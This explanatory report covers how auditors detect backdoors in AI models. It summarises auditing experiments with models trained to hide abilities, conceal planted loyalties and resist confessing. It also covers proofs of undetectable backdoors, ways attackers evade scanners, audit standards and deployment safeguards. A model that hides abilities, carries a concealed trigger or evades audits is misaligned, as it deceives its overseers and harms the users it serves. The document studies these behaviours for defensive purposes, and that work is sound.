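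The other side deliberately made the task difficult by teaching the harmless models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, which the auditors mistook for signs of deception. Training was still the most useful tool. Training on one correct example from a test restored the full performance of every model that had been hiding its abilities on that test, but it sometimes improved a harmless model too. The exercise shows that a serious audit can fail, but it involved only one team and five models, so it can't establish how often audits fail in general.

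Lamerton and Roger measured how much an auditor needs to know in advance to detect a model's loyalty to a politician. Their models encouraged extreme acts in about 70% of the conversations that met the planted condition. An auditor who didn't know which politician the model favoured never detected the loyalty with any of five questioning techniques, even when told what kind of user triggered it. Knowing the politician's name helped a little.

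They also swapped in the names of four other politicians, much as in a paired-prompt test. An auditor given both the name and the condition got the planted behaviour in 18% of attempts for the right politician and in 4% to 8% for the others. An automated auditor given only the name found no meaningful difference. Swapping names therefore works only if the rest of the prompt is already close to the planted condition.

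AI agents can repeat such exercises far more often than people can. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. This standard is generous, because an auditor with ten guesses still has to find out which one is right.

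| Exercise | What the auditor had | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Prompts, transcripts and internal activations | 1 of 5 models |
| Taylor and colleagues | The same, plus training | 2 of 5 models |
| Lamerton and Roger | Prompts, without the politician's name | 0% of responses |
| Lamerton and Roger | Direct questions, with the politician's name | 10% to 17% of responses |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | 35.5% of runs |
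| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat, plus a tool that has the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat, plus changes to activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% of runs |

More access did not always help. Changing the models' activations made them report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. The text-continuation tool counts as black-box, but it leaves out the usual chat format, which anyone with the weights can do but many closed services don't allow. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

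In one of its hidden behaviours, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this in ordinary chat. When the agent used a tool that made the model write the user's messages as well as its own, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The tool was much less useful on models with the strongest training against confessing.

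The software company could use the same method to improve its list of conditions. It could have the coding assistant invent several hundred user messages. The company would then note which organisations and topics come up unusually often and run paired-prompt tests on those first.

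## How much a clean test result shows

Suppose the software company scans its coding assistant, runs its paired-prompt tests and finds nothing. A backdoor is now less likely than it was before the tests. How much less likely depends on how good the tests are and how likely a backdoor was to begin with.

### What a scanner's verdict is worth

A scanner's sensitivity is the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean models it flags. The base rate is the share of models from a given source that have a backdoor.

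Nobody knows what fraction of models have backdoors, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor, and the scanner detects 80% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The table shows the scan results for 100,000 such models, and for 100,000 from a suspect source where 1 in 10 has a backdoor.

| | Ordinary source | Suspect source |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 100 | 10,000 |
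| Backdoored models flagged | 80 | 8,000 |
| Backdoored models missed | 20 | 2,000 |
| Clean models flagged | 4,995 | 4,500 |
| Clean models cleared | 94,905 | 85,500 |
| Share of flagged models with a backdoor | 1.6% | 64% |
| Share of cleared models with a backdoor | 0.02% | 2.3% |

For a model from the ordinary source, a clean result lowers the risk of a backdoor from 0.1% to about 0.02%. Most alarms for this source are false because clean models far outnumber backdoored ones. Most alarms for the suspect source are right, but a model that passes is still about 23 times as likely to have a backdoor as an unscanned model from the ordinary source. The company would therefore reduce its risk more by switching to the ordinary source than by scanning models from the suspect one.

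The same calculation is quicker with odds, the probability of a backdoor divided by the probability of none. A clean result multiplies the odds by

(1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate) = 0.20 / 0.95 ≈ 0.21

and an alarm multiplies them by

sensitivity / false-alarm rate = 0.80 / 0.05 = 16

A second alarm from an equally good scanner would raise the probability that a model from the ordinary source has a backdoor from 1.6% to about 20%, but only if the two scanners err independently. Two scanners that both look for memorised phrases will probably miss the same topic-based trigger, so a second clean result may add little evidence.

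Test collections can make a scanner look better than it would be in use, because so many of the models in them are backdoored. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, ran a detector called PICCOLO on 140 models from the TrojAI programme, half of them backdoored. It caught 81% of the backdoored models and cleared 96% of the clean ones, so about 95% of its alarms were right. If only 1 in 1,000 models were backdoored, about 2% of its alarms would be right.

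### Ten thousand prompts without a failure

Behavioural tests produce a count of failures, and the count may be zero. If a model fails on a share *p* of prompts, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still give a clean run 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a model doesn't fail on any of 10,000 random prompts, an auditor can use the rule of three to say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 0.03% of such prompts. A service that answers a million such prompts a day could still have up to about 300 failures a day.

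The limit applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. Suppose one in a million of the assistant's prompts involves the bank, and the backdoor works every time. A random sample of 10,000 prompts would have a 99% chance of containing none that involve the bank, and the model would then pass. The auditor's statement about the overall failure rate would be correct but of no use to the bank. A clean run of 300 prompts drawn from the bank's own projects would be much more useful, because it would give a limit of about 1% for the failure rate on those projects. If the trigger is a secret phrase that ordinary prompts never contain, testing with ordinary prompts won't reveal the backdoor, however many are used.

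The rule also applies to scanners. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. If the false-alarm rate in the first example were 20% instead of 5%, only 0.4% of flagged models would have a backdoor.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

An attacker can also design a backdoor so that no practical test will find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested sum, so that the classifier approves it.

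They proved two results. One covers any classifier, but only against an auditor with black-box access. It uses digital signatures, which publishers also use to sign model files. The firm adds a check to the classifier that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's normal decision. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key, so the auditor cannot find any application on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. An auditor with the weights might notice the check, but still could not trigger it.

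This proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

The other result holds even if the auditor has the weights and the training data, but it covers only simple networks with one hidden layer. In the main version, the classifier's decision is the sign of

Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

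Here *x* is the list of numbers that describes an application. The firm draws the *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ at random and leaves them fixed, so training sets only the weights *w*ᵢ. A dishonest firm chooses a secret list *k* and draws the *g*ᵢ so that every product *g*ᵢ · *k* is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an application then shifts each cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign, so the sum also changes sign and a rejection becomes an approval.

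The firm can follow the agreed training procedure exactly and tamper only with the random numbers. Telling the tampered numbers from untampered ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar construction, for neural networks that use a different function instead of the cosine, relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a group of points hidden in a random graph that are all connected to each other.

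Both assumptions are unproven, but they have held up so far. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) notes that decades of work have produced no efficient algorithm for small planted cliques. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a quantum attack on some lattices with a special algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without that structure, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them. The proof about loan classifiers doesn't depend on that structure.

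The cosine backdoor is also practical to build. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it with ordinary scientific software, and their statistical tests found no difference from clean models. But anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add that an outsider can find more effective manipulations of this classifier without the key, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage.

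### How far the proof reaches language models

The proof that a backdoor can be hidden from an auditor with the weights does not cover ordinary language models. It requires a layer of random numbers that training does not change, whereas ordinary language models have many layers and training adjusts nearly all their weights. Bogdanov and colleagues constructed backdoors for deeper networks that are almost impossible to detect even with unlimited computing power, but their networks also begin with a fixed random layer.

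Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They assume that the developer obfuscates every model before release, which means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can tell how it works. They also assume a method for hiding messages in ordinary text. Their construction is purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe this kind of obfuscation as far from practical. A buyer could also refuse an obfuscated model.

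More worryingly, Draguns and colleagues showed in 2024 how an attacker could write cryptography directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. An auditor could then read every weight and still have no efficient way to find an input that triggers the backdoor. This is weaker than undetectability, because the auditor may notice that something odd is there.

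Attackers who can only poison training data are more limited. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the trigger rule enters the model only through the training labels, meaning which inputs the attacker pairs with the planted reply. If training can teach the model the rule from those examples, an auditor with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such an auditor to learn.

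Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one position in the list, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the auditor's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, neither did better than guessing.

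This helps an auditor who already has examples of the trigger, for instance from the logs of an attack. It doesn't provide the first examples or show whether a model has a backdoor. Kaneko also tried to get examples by running PICCOLO on the backdoored models, with the planted reply known. This worked well when the trigger was one or two phrases, but when the trigger required ten phrases at once, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

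### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some models can be cleared of a backdoor's effects without first checking whether they have one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. Suppose the program works with remainders after division by 100, and the user wants 70 + 25. The user picks a random number, say 38, and asks for 70 + 38, which gives 8, and 25 − 38, which gives 87. The user then asks for 8 + 87 and gets the right answer, 95. Each question looks random, so an attacker cannot target the user's real one. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

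The method works because addition has a simple structure. The proofs cover tasks where the right answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple rules. Nobody knows how to split a request for a computer program into random requests whose answers combine into the right program, so the method does not yet help with language models.

Extra training is a more obvious remedy, but it isn't guaranteed to work. The 2022 work on loan classifiers also proved that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that it behaves the same but does not change under further training by gradient descent, the standard method. A buyer would notice that the training had no effect, though, and could reject the model.

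A defender can also judge each input as it arrives instead of judging the whole model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues proved in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) that an efficient defender can recognise a randomly chosen trigger this way if the model belongs to a class of functions that can be learned efficiently. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do this for programs in general.

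### Attackers make mistakes

Perfect backdoors are provably possible, but real attackers may not build one. Skilled researchers made the backdoors that Microsoft studied, yet these leaked their training examples and often responded to fragments of the trigger. The cryptographic attacks require control of the weights or the training process, so the threat comes mainly from dishonest developers and people who alter finished models.

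Screening also makes attacks harder. ProjectDiscovery's backdoor cost under $50, partly because it did not have to pass inspection. If a hub scanned every upload, an attacker would have to hide the backdoor as well as plant it. Tanveer's failed attempts to keep weight changes inconspicuous suggest that hiding a backdoor can be difficult.

An attacker can download a public scanner and keep altering the model until it passes. A clean result is therefore no evidence against an attacker who does this, although it still helps rule out careless ones. Microsoft therefore recommends its scanner as one part of a wider defence.

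### From planted backdoors to unknown ones

Researchers measure a test's sensitivity on backdoors they planted themselves, because nobody has a collection of real attackers' backdoors. Testing more planted backdoors makes the measurement more precise, but it cannot show whether real ones are similar.

How intensively an attacker trains a model can greatly affect whether a detector finds the backdoor. Yan and colleagues planted backdoors in a small text classifier using the usual training, a gentler version that stopped as soon as the backdoor worked, and a much more aggressive version. With aggressive training, one detector's success on a hate-speech dataset fell from 100% to 0%. The detector had learned to recognise backdoored models from examples, and aggressive training changed the weights so much that the new models no longer resembled those examples.

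Aggressive training also defeated detectors that search for a trigger step by step, because only the exact trigger worked. With gentle training, the search could find the trigger, but the trigger's effect was too weak for the detector to recognise. The study used one small model and simple sorting tasks, so the figures may not apply to large language models. But it shows that an attacker may be able to evade a detector just by changing ordinary training settings.

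Prior knowledge also inflates measured success, as it did when Hughes and colleagues put the planted trigger among their candidates.

An auditor can allow for this by repeating the calculation with a lower sensitivity. If the scanner in the first example catches only 20% of unknown backdoors instead of 80%, a clean result lowers the risk from 0.1% to 0.084%. If it catches only 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, a clean result does not change the risk.

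## What a standard for backdoor audits would have to specify

A clean audit result is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor unless the auditor's error rates are known, and none of the main AI standards requires auditors to measure them. The standards do cover some preliminary steps, such as keeping records of training data.

### What existing standards require

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) gives organisations general advice on identifying, measuring and managing risks. It names data poisoning as a security concern but lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, and Özcan and colleagues note that following it is voluntary. NIST's separate taxonomy of attacks on machine learning covers backdoors directly, but it is a reference work and sets no requirements. In it, NIST describes protecting models against poisoning by a supplier as a critical open problem, and finds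 defence especially difficult when the attacker may control the training code.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) covers how an organisation manages its AI work, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. A company can earn a certificate under it without anyone having searched a particular model for a backdoor.

The most specific document is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from one of Europe's official standards bodies. The table lists the provisions that matter most for backdoors.

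| Topic | What ETSI requires | What ETSI only recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Developers and deployers analyse threats to their systems | They include data poisoning in the analysis |
| Training data | Developers document where public training data came from and how they obtained it | They record the web address and the date of collection |
| Model files | Developers publish hashes of the components they share | |
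| Testing | Developers and deployers re-run evaluations on released models they plan to use | They use independent security testers |
| Changes | Developers provide security updates where possible | They retest after a major update as if the model were new |
| Operation | Deployers log what the system and its users do | They search the logs for unexpected behaviour |
| Findings | Developers and deployers publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Developers share their test results with deployers |

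The word "backdoor" does not appear in these requirements, although ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) lists backdoor attacks separately from poisoning. An attacker can add a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, without poisoning any data, so a developer could keep perfect records of its training data and still distribute a model with a backdoor.

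ETSI doesn't set a pass mark either. A deployer has to re-run evaluations, but can choose which ones and decide what result would be unacceptable. The nearest thing to a pass mark is in ETSI's work on security testing, as summarised by KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus. There, a test case passes if it detects no vulnerability, but that result applies only to the one test and not to the whole model.

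Harmonised European standards will give companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but they are still awaiting approval, according to a guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

### Which backdoors the audit covers

A standard should first require the auditor to state which of the five entry points, which types of trigger and which kinds of harm the audit covers. Otherwise, readers may assume that a scan for fixed phrases also covered triggers based on the topic or the customer.

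The standard also has to define what the auditor examines. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should assess a whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. For example, an auditor might clear a company's best-known model without seeing a version the company fine-tuned for one customer. An auditor might also test a model with different tools and standing instructions from the ones customers use.

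This approach suits a large developer, but an auditor cannot interview whoever is behind an anonymous Hugging Face account. A standard therefore needs one audit for model files and another for developers. The file audit can deal with malicious re-uploads and edited weights. Dealing properly with a dishonest employee requires the developer audit, because much of the evidence would be in the developer's training logs and access records.

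### What the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reports that, up to January 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models had mostly worked with black-box access. It distinguishes black-box access from three other kinds. The table shows what each adds to a search for backdoors and who can get it.

| Access | What it adds | Open-weight model | Closed model |
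|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box: inputs and outputs | Paired-prompt tests | Anyone | Any customer, within usage limits |
| Grey-box: some internal information, such as word probabilities | More efficient searches for harmful inputs | Anyone | If the developer agrees |
| White-box: weights and internal computations | Trigger scans, weight comparisons, fine-tuning a copy | Anyone | If the developer agrees |
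| Outside-the-box: training data, code and records | Searches for poisoned examples, and tracing a fault to its source | Seldom anyone outside the developer | If the developer agrees |

Casper and colleagues consider black-box tests unreliable for finding backdoors because the auditor has to guess which inputs matter. With white-box access, an auditor can sometimes find evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters conservatives and liberals differently. If the model's internal activations contain no information about the user's politics, it probably treats both groups alike. This method would rarely help the software company, because a coding model that reads a bank's name in a file will almost certainly represent that name internally, whether or not it has a backdoor.

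*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, which lets auditors see how the system behaves in use. A backdoor audit needs both the weights and tests of the finished product, with the tools and instructions that customers will use. However, the AuditBench experiments showed that more access doesn't guarantee a better audit.

Developers of closed models worry that auditors will leak their weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses on the developer's servers without copying anything, or having them work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements. The first option could still expose the weights, because an auditor who can request enough of the model's internal values may be able to reconstruct them.

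The developer of an open-weight model has already published the weights, so it needs such arrangements only for its training data and records. It could let an auditor search the data on its premises without publishing it, which would be more complete access than most closed developers offer.

### How much assurance to buy

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor has verified and how much they have taken on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

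| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, plus some internal documents | The company's statements are true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | The samples are representative and the company isn't deceiving the auditor |
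| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All weights, training data and records of computing use | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat |

AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits assume that the developer isn't deceiving the auditor, so they might catch a backdoor that came from a poisoned web page but couldn't rule out one the developer planted and hid. An AAL-3 audit could detect most concealment. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become feasible by early 2027, and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

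Open-weight models don't fit neatly into these levels. Anyone who downloads one has the access to its weights that a closed developer would grant only at AAL-3, but may know less about its training than an auditor at AAL-1. A single level wouldn't show this difference, so a standard for backdoor audits should list access to weights and access to training records separately.

These prices also rule out full audits for most of the millions of models on Hugging Face. For modified copies, a standard needs a cheap audit that hubs can largely automate, such as comparing the weights with the original and running a trigger scan. Full audits make more sense for popular base models, since one audit can benefit everyone who builds on them.

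### Required tests

A fixed list of tests makes audits comparable, but attackers can learn from it what to avoid. If auditors choose everything themselves, companies can look for an auditor who chooses easy tests. Brundage and colleagues want standard criteria and a standard process, with auditors free to choose their methods and to widen the audit if they find something odd.

A standard for backdoor audits could require the auditor, at minimum, to check the model's origin, compare its weights with the original weights if they exist, scan for triggers, and run paired-prompt tests that record every command the model issues. The auditor would spend the rest of the time on whatever seems most suspicious.

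Auditors should also register their plan before they start, stating the questions, the measurements and what would count as a failure. This matters for paired-prompt tests because some differences will appear by chance. With a registered plan, readers can see how many comparisons the auditor made and whether they chose the threshold after seeing the results.

### Testing the auditor

The most important requirement is calibration, which means measuring how often an auditor finds backdoors that somebody else has planted. The organiser gives the auditor a batch of models, some clean and some containing known backdoors, without revealing which models have backdoors or how many do.

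The clean models should include ordinary fine-tunes and quantized copies, and some should have odd but harmless behaviors, so that an auditor can't score well just by noticing that a model has changed. Without any clean models, a scanner that rates every model as at least suspicious, as Tanveer's did, would look perfect. Tanveer therefore presents that scanner as a tool for investigating models rather than approving them.

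The batch doesn't have to be enormous. If an auditor finds the backdoor in all *n* seeded models, the lowest detection rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

An auditor who finds the backdoor in all 14 of 14 backdoored models can claim, with 95% confidence, a detection rate above about 81%. An auditor who raises no false alarm on 59 clean models can claim, with the same confidence, a false-alarm rate below 5%. Auditors should be tested separately on backdoors triggered by fixed phrases, dates, topics and types of user, since a method may work well on one type of trigger and fail on another. Testing all four types would take 14 models for each, plus 59 clean ones, or 115 in total. At $50 each, roughly what ProjectDiscovery spent on its 7-billion-weight model, they would cost less than $6,000. The largest models would cost much more.

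The seeded models should come from the same base model as the one under audit, because a scanner that works on one model may fail on another. Any independent laboratory can make them from an open-weight model. With a closed model, only the developer or an outsider working on the developer's servers can make them, so the company under audit would help create the test used to evaluate its auditor.

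A good score doesn't show how an auditor would do against a real attacker. But the organiser can make the exercise harder by inviting a separate team to hide backdoors from the auditor's known methods, and by varying how intensively that team trains the backdoors into the model.

### Error rates and the pass mark

The auditor should report the calibration results as counts for each type of trigger, such as 14 of 14 for fixed phrases and 6 of 14 for topics. A single overall percentage would hide the weaker result on topics.

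A pass mark for auditors makes more sense than one for models. A standard could, for example, refuse to recognise an audit for fixed phrases unless the auditor had found at least 80% of seeded ones. A pass mark for models would give buyers a certificate to look for, but it would also give companies a reason to choose weak auditors, since a model would pass most easily with one. Brundage and colleagues warn that people start optimising for a measurement once it becomes a compliance target.

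A limit on the model itself is also reasonable when an auditor can count the harm. The software company could require that no customer's name raise the rate of security flaws by more than 5 percentage points. An auditor should then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below that limit, because a small test with a wide interval can easily miss a real difference.

### Publishing the tests or keeping them secret

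Publishing an audit's tests lets outsiders find mistakes in them, repeat the audit and compare models fairly. Casper and colleagues argue in their later work on open-weight models that a rigorous science of managing these models' risks depends on openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

The argument for keeping audit tests secret is that a developer who knows them can train a model to do well on them without fixing the underlying fault. Attackers can also tune a backdoored model to evade a published scanner. If the list of customers in a paired-prompt test is public, an attacker can target a customer who isn't on it.

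Secret tests may be flawed, and an auditor could drop the ones that gave awkward results. The best compromise is to publish the methods, scoring rules and calibration results, and keep the prompts, conditions and seeded models secret. The auditor can publish a hash of the secret material before the audit, so that an oversight body can later check that the auditor used all of it and changed nothing. Once a set of prompts is out of date, the auditor can publish it for others to examine.

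Open weights make it easier to keep test prompts secret because the auditor can run the model on its own machines. With a closed model, the prompts normally pass through the developer's servers. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on these prompts without the auditor's consent. Auditors can also put canaries, distinctive strings of text, in their tests. If a later model reproduces one, the developer has probably trained on the test.

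Secure hardware might protect both sides by hiding the prompts from the developer and the weights from the auditor. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on one client has a reason not to upset it. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, that payment never depend on the audit's result, and that people wait before moving between auditing firms and the companies they audit. In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Specialist AI auditors may find this limit hard to meet because there are so few leading developers.

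Even an auditor paid a fixed fee may expect a favourable report to bring more work. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay. For open-weight models, the obvious candidates to pay are the businesses that use them, the hubs that distribute them, and insurers. But each business would prefer to let the others pay, since everyone benefits from one published audit. A joint fund or a small levy on commercial users would avoid this problem.

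A standard should make auditors disclose ties to a model's competitors as well as to its developer. Cohere and Booz Allen, which both reported problems with Chinese models, had commercial interests, though their findings may still be right. Ties to governments matter too, because an audit of a Chinese model by an American agency, or the reverse, will convince few people in the other country. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, with several governments able to appoint and remove its board members.

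### When the result expires

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a certificate should lapse automatically after a material change, but acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of "material". For weights, the safest rule is to end the certificate after any change. Tanveer's backdoor in Phi-2 took less than six minutes to plant. On eight ordinary prompts, it altered the model's predictions about 3,770 times less than changing the random seed altered those of a fine-tuned GPT-2. The ratio is only a rough guide because the models differ, but a rule that allowed ordinary variation in training would probably have missed this backdoor.

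A strict rule that a certificate covers only the exact weights audited is easy to apply by comparing hashes. But every quantized copy would lose its certificate, and many people run only quantized copies. The standard could let an auditor extend a certificate to a quantized copy by producing that copy directly from the audited weights and repeating the behavioural tests on it.

The weights can also stay the same while the system around them changes. A new tool or different standing instructions may allow a backdoor to do damage for the first time, so the certificate should specify the configuration that the auditor tested.

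Models that keep learning from their users need repeated audits, because a one-off audit would be out of date almost immediately. NIST describes three real cases of poisoning, involving Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-checking service VirusTotal. In all three, attackers exploited the system's continual updates after release. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) specifies automated, repeated checks. ETSI (2026) introduced the specification by arguing that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient.

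Finally, a certificate needs an expiry date even if the audited system doesn't change, because researchers will discover new kinds of backdoor and better ways to find them.

### What to do with a finding

An auditor who finds something suspicious should first say how strong the evidence is. A standard could distinguish unexplained behaviour, harm that reliably appears under a known condition, and evidence that somebody planted the behaviour. The upload attempt by Alibaba's model would count as unexplained behaviour. The auditor should keep the exact file, prompts and logs so that others can check the finding.

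Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell the maker privately and allow time for a repair before they publish. Brundage and colleagues similarly let a company correct factual errors in a draft report and respond to its conclusions, with its objections on record. Telling the developer first works badly if it may have planted the backdoor, because the delay gives it time to prepare an excuse while users remain exposed. In that case, the auditor should go to an oversight body first.

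Whether to publish the trigger depends on who would activate it. If an attacker must type a secret phrase, publishing the phrase would let anyone attack the companies still running the model. The auditor could instead publish the model file's hash and advise people to stop using that file. If ordinary users would set off the backdoor unknowingly, as the bank's programmers would, they need to know the trigger to protect themselves.

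### A one-page audit statement

Most buyers won't read a full audit report, so the standard should require a one-page statement in a fixed format. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to give its scope, anything the auditor left out and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning. The example below applies this format to Northgate Coder, the invented fine-tune of an Alibaba model described earlier, and adds the auditor's calibration results. All the results are also invented.

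| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Model | Northgate Coder 1.2, SHA-256 hash 9f2c…e41b, tested inside Northgate Assistant 3.0 |
| Question | Does the model write less secure code, or issue commands nobody requested, under a hidden condition? |
| Auditor | Independent laboratory; fixed fee from three banks that use the model; no other ties to Northgate, Alibaba or their competitors |
| Access | All weights, and Northgate's 18,000 fine-tuning examples. No access to Alibaba's training data or staff |
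| Trigger scan | No trigger found |
| Customer names | 200 tasks under each of 30 names. Largest rise in security flaws: 2 percentage points (95% interval −0.5 to 4.5). Limit set in advance: 5 points |
| Commands | None unrequested in 3,000 tasks, so probably fewer than 1 in 1,000 on similar tasks |
| Auditor's record on seeded models | Found 14 of 14 fixed phrases, 13 of 14 dates, 8 of 14 types of user and 6 of 14 topics; 2 false alarms on 59 clean models |
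| Not tested | Other customers' names; triggers that combine several conditions; quantized copies; use with internet access |
| Conclusion | These tests found no backdoor. They cannot rule one out, especially one that responds to a topic or was already in Alibaba's original |
| Valid until | 4 June 2027, or any earlier change to the weights, standing instructions or tools |
| Secret material | Hash of the prompts and names published before the audit. Customers may ask whether their own name was on the list |

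## Deploying a model that may still carry a backdoor

Even a good audit leaves some chance of a backdoor, so a company that adopts the model has to limit what a backdoor could do. It can take its decisions in this order:

1. List what the model will be able to read, change and send, and decide whether the job is worth the risk.
2. Take away every permission the job doesn't need, and choose which outputs and actions somebody must check.
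3. Choose between running the model in-house and using a hosted service.
4. Decide whether to try to remove a backdoor that nobody has found.
5. Prepare a replacement and rehearse the switch.

### What the model can read, change and send

A backdoor can use only the permissions that the surrounding software gives the model. To steal data, the model must be able to read it and send it somewhere. To sabotage something, the model must be able to change it, or people must act on what the model writes. Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, argues that a mediocre model with broad permission to make changes can be more dangerous than a better model in a tightly closed environment. The table shows three jobs a company could give the same model.

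| | Offline summariser | Customer assistant | Coding agent with credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can read | Documents that staff give it | Customers' messages and account records | Source code, passwords and access keys |
| Can change | Nothing | Bookings, addresses and small refunds | Code, settings and anything its credentials open |
| Can send | A summary to one member of staff | Replies to the public | Data to any internet address |
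| Who could set off a backdoor | The author of a document | Anyone who writes to it | Anyone whose text the agent reads, or a customer who unknowingly matches the trigger |
| Likely harm | A slanted or incomplete summary | Leaked records and false refunds | Stolen credentials and security flaws in customers' products |

A backdoor might make the summariser leave out an important clause in a contract, but it could not let an attacker steal the contract. Staff who check the summary's main points against the contract would catch many of these omissions.

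The customer assistant is more exposed because an attacker can type a secret phrase into it. Ordinary software, not the model, should therefore check who has logged in and give the model only that customer's record. The model then cannot reveal another customer's record, whatever the attacker types.

The coding agent has everything that ProjectDiscovery's altered model needed to steal credentials.

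A rough calculation shows how much the permissions matter. Suppose the model has a 0.02% chance of containing a backdoor, the figure for a scanned model from the ordinary source in the earlier example. Suppose a backdoor would cost the company $10,000 in the summariser, $1 million in the customer assistant and $50 million in the coding agent. The expected losses are $2, $200 and $10,000.

If the company cuts the coding agent off from its customers' live systems and the possible damage falls to $2 million, the expected loss falls to $400. This is a 25-fold reduction, whereas the scan reduced the risk only fivefold. The company also knows more about what its agent can reach than about how many backdoors a scanner misses. But expected loss is a poor guide when a loss would bankrupt the company, so it might sensibly refuse some uses even if a backdoor is very unlikely.

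### Limits and checks around the model

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance, *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*. Scovetta (2026) introduced it for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security, the guidance sorts the risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction, and bias) and 30 narrower types. If a model has no signature, the two companies want the deployer to record its integrity as an open risk, so that somebody has to deal with it or knowingly accept it.

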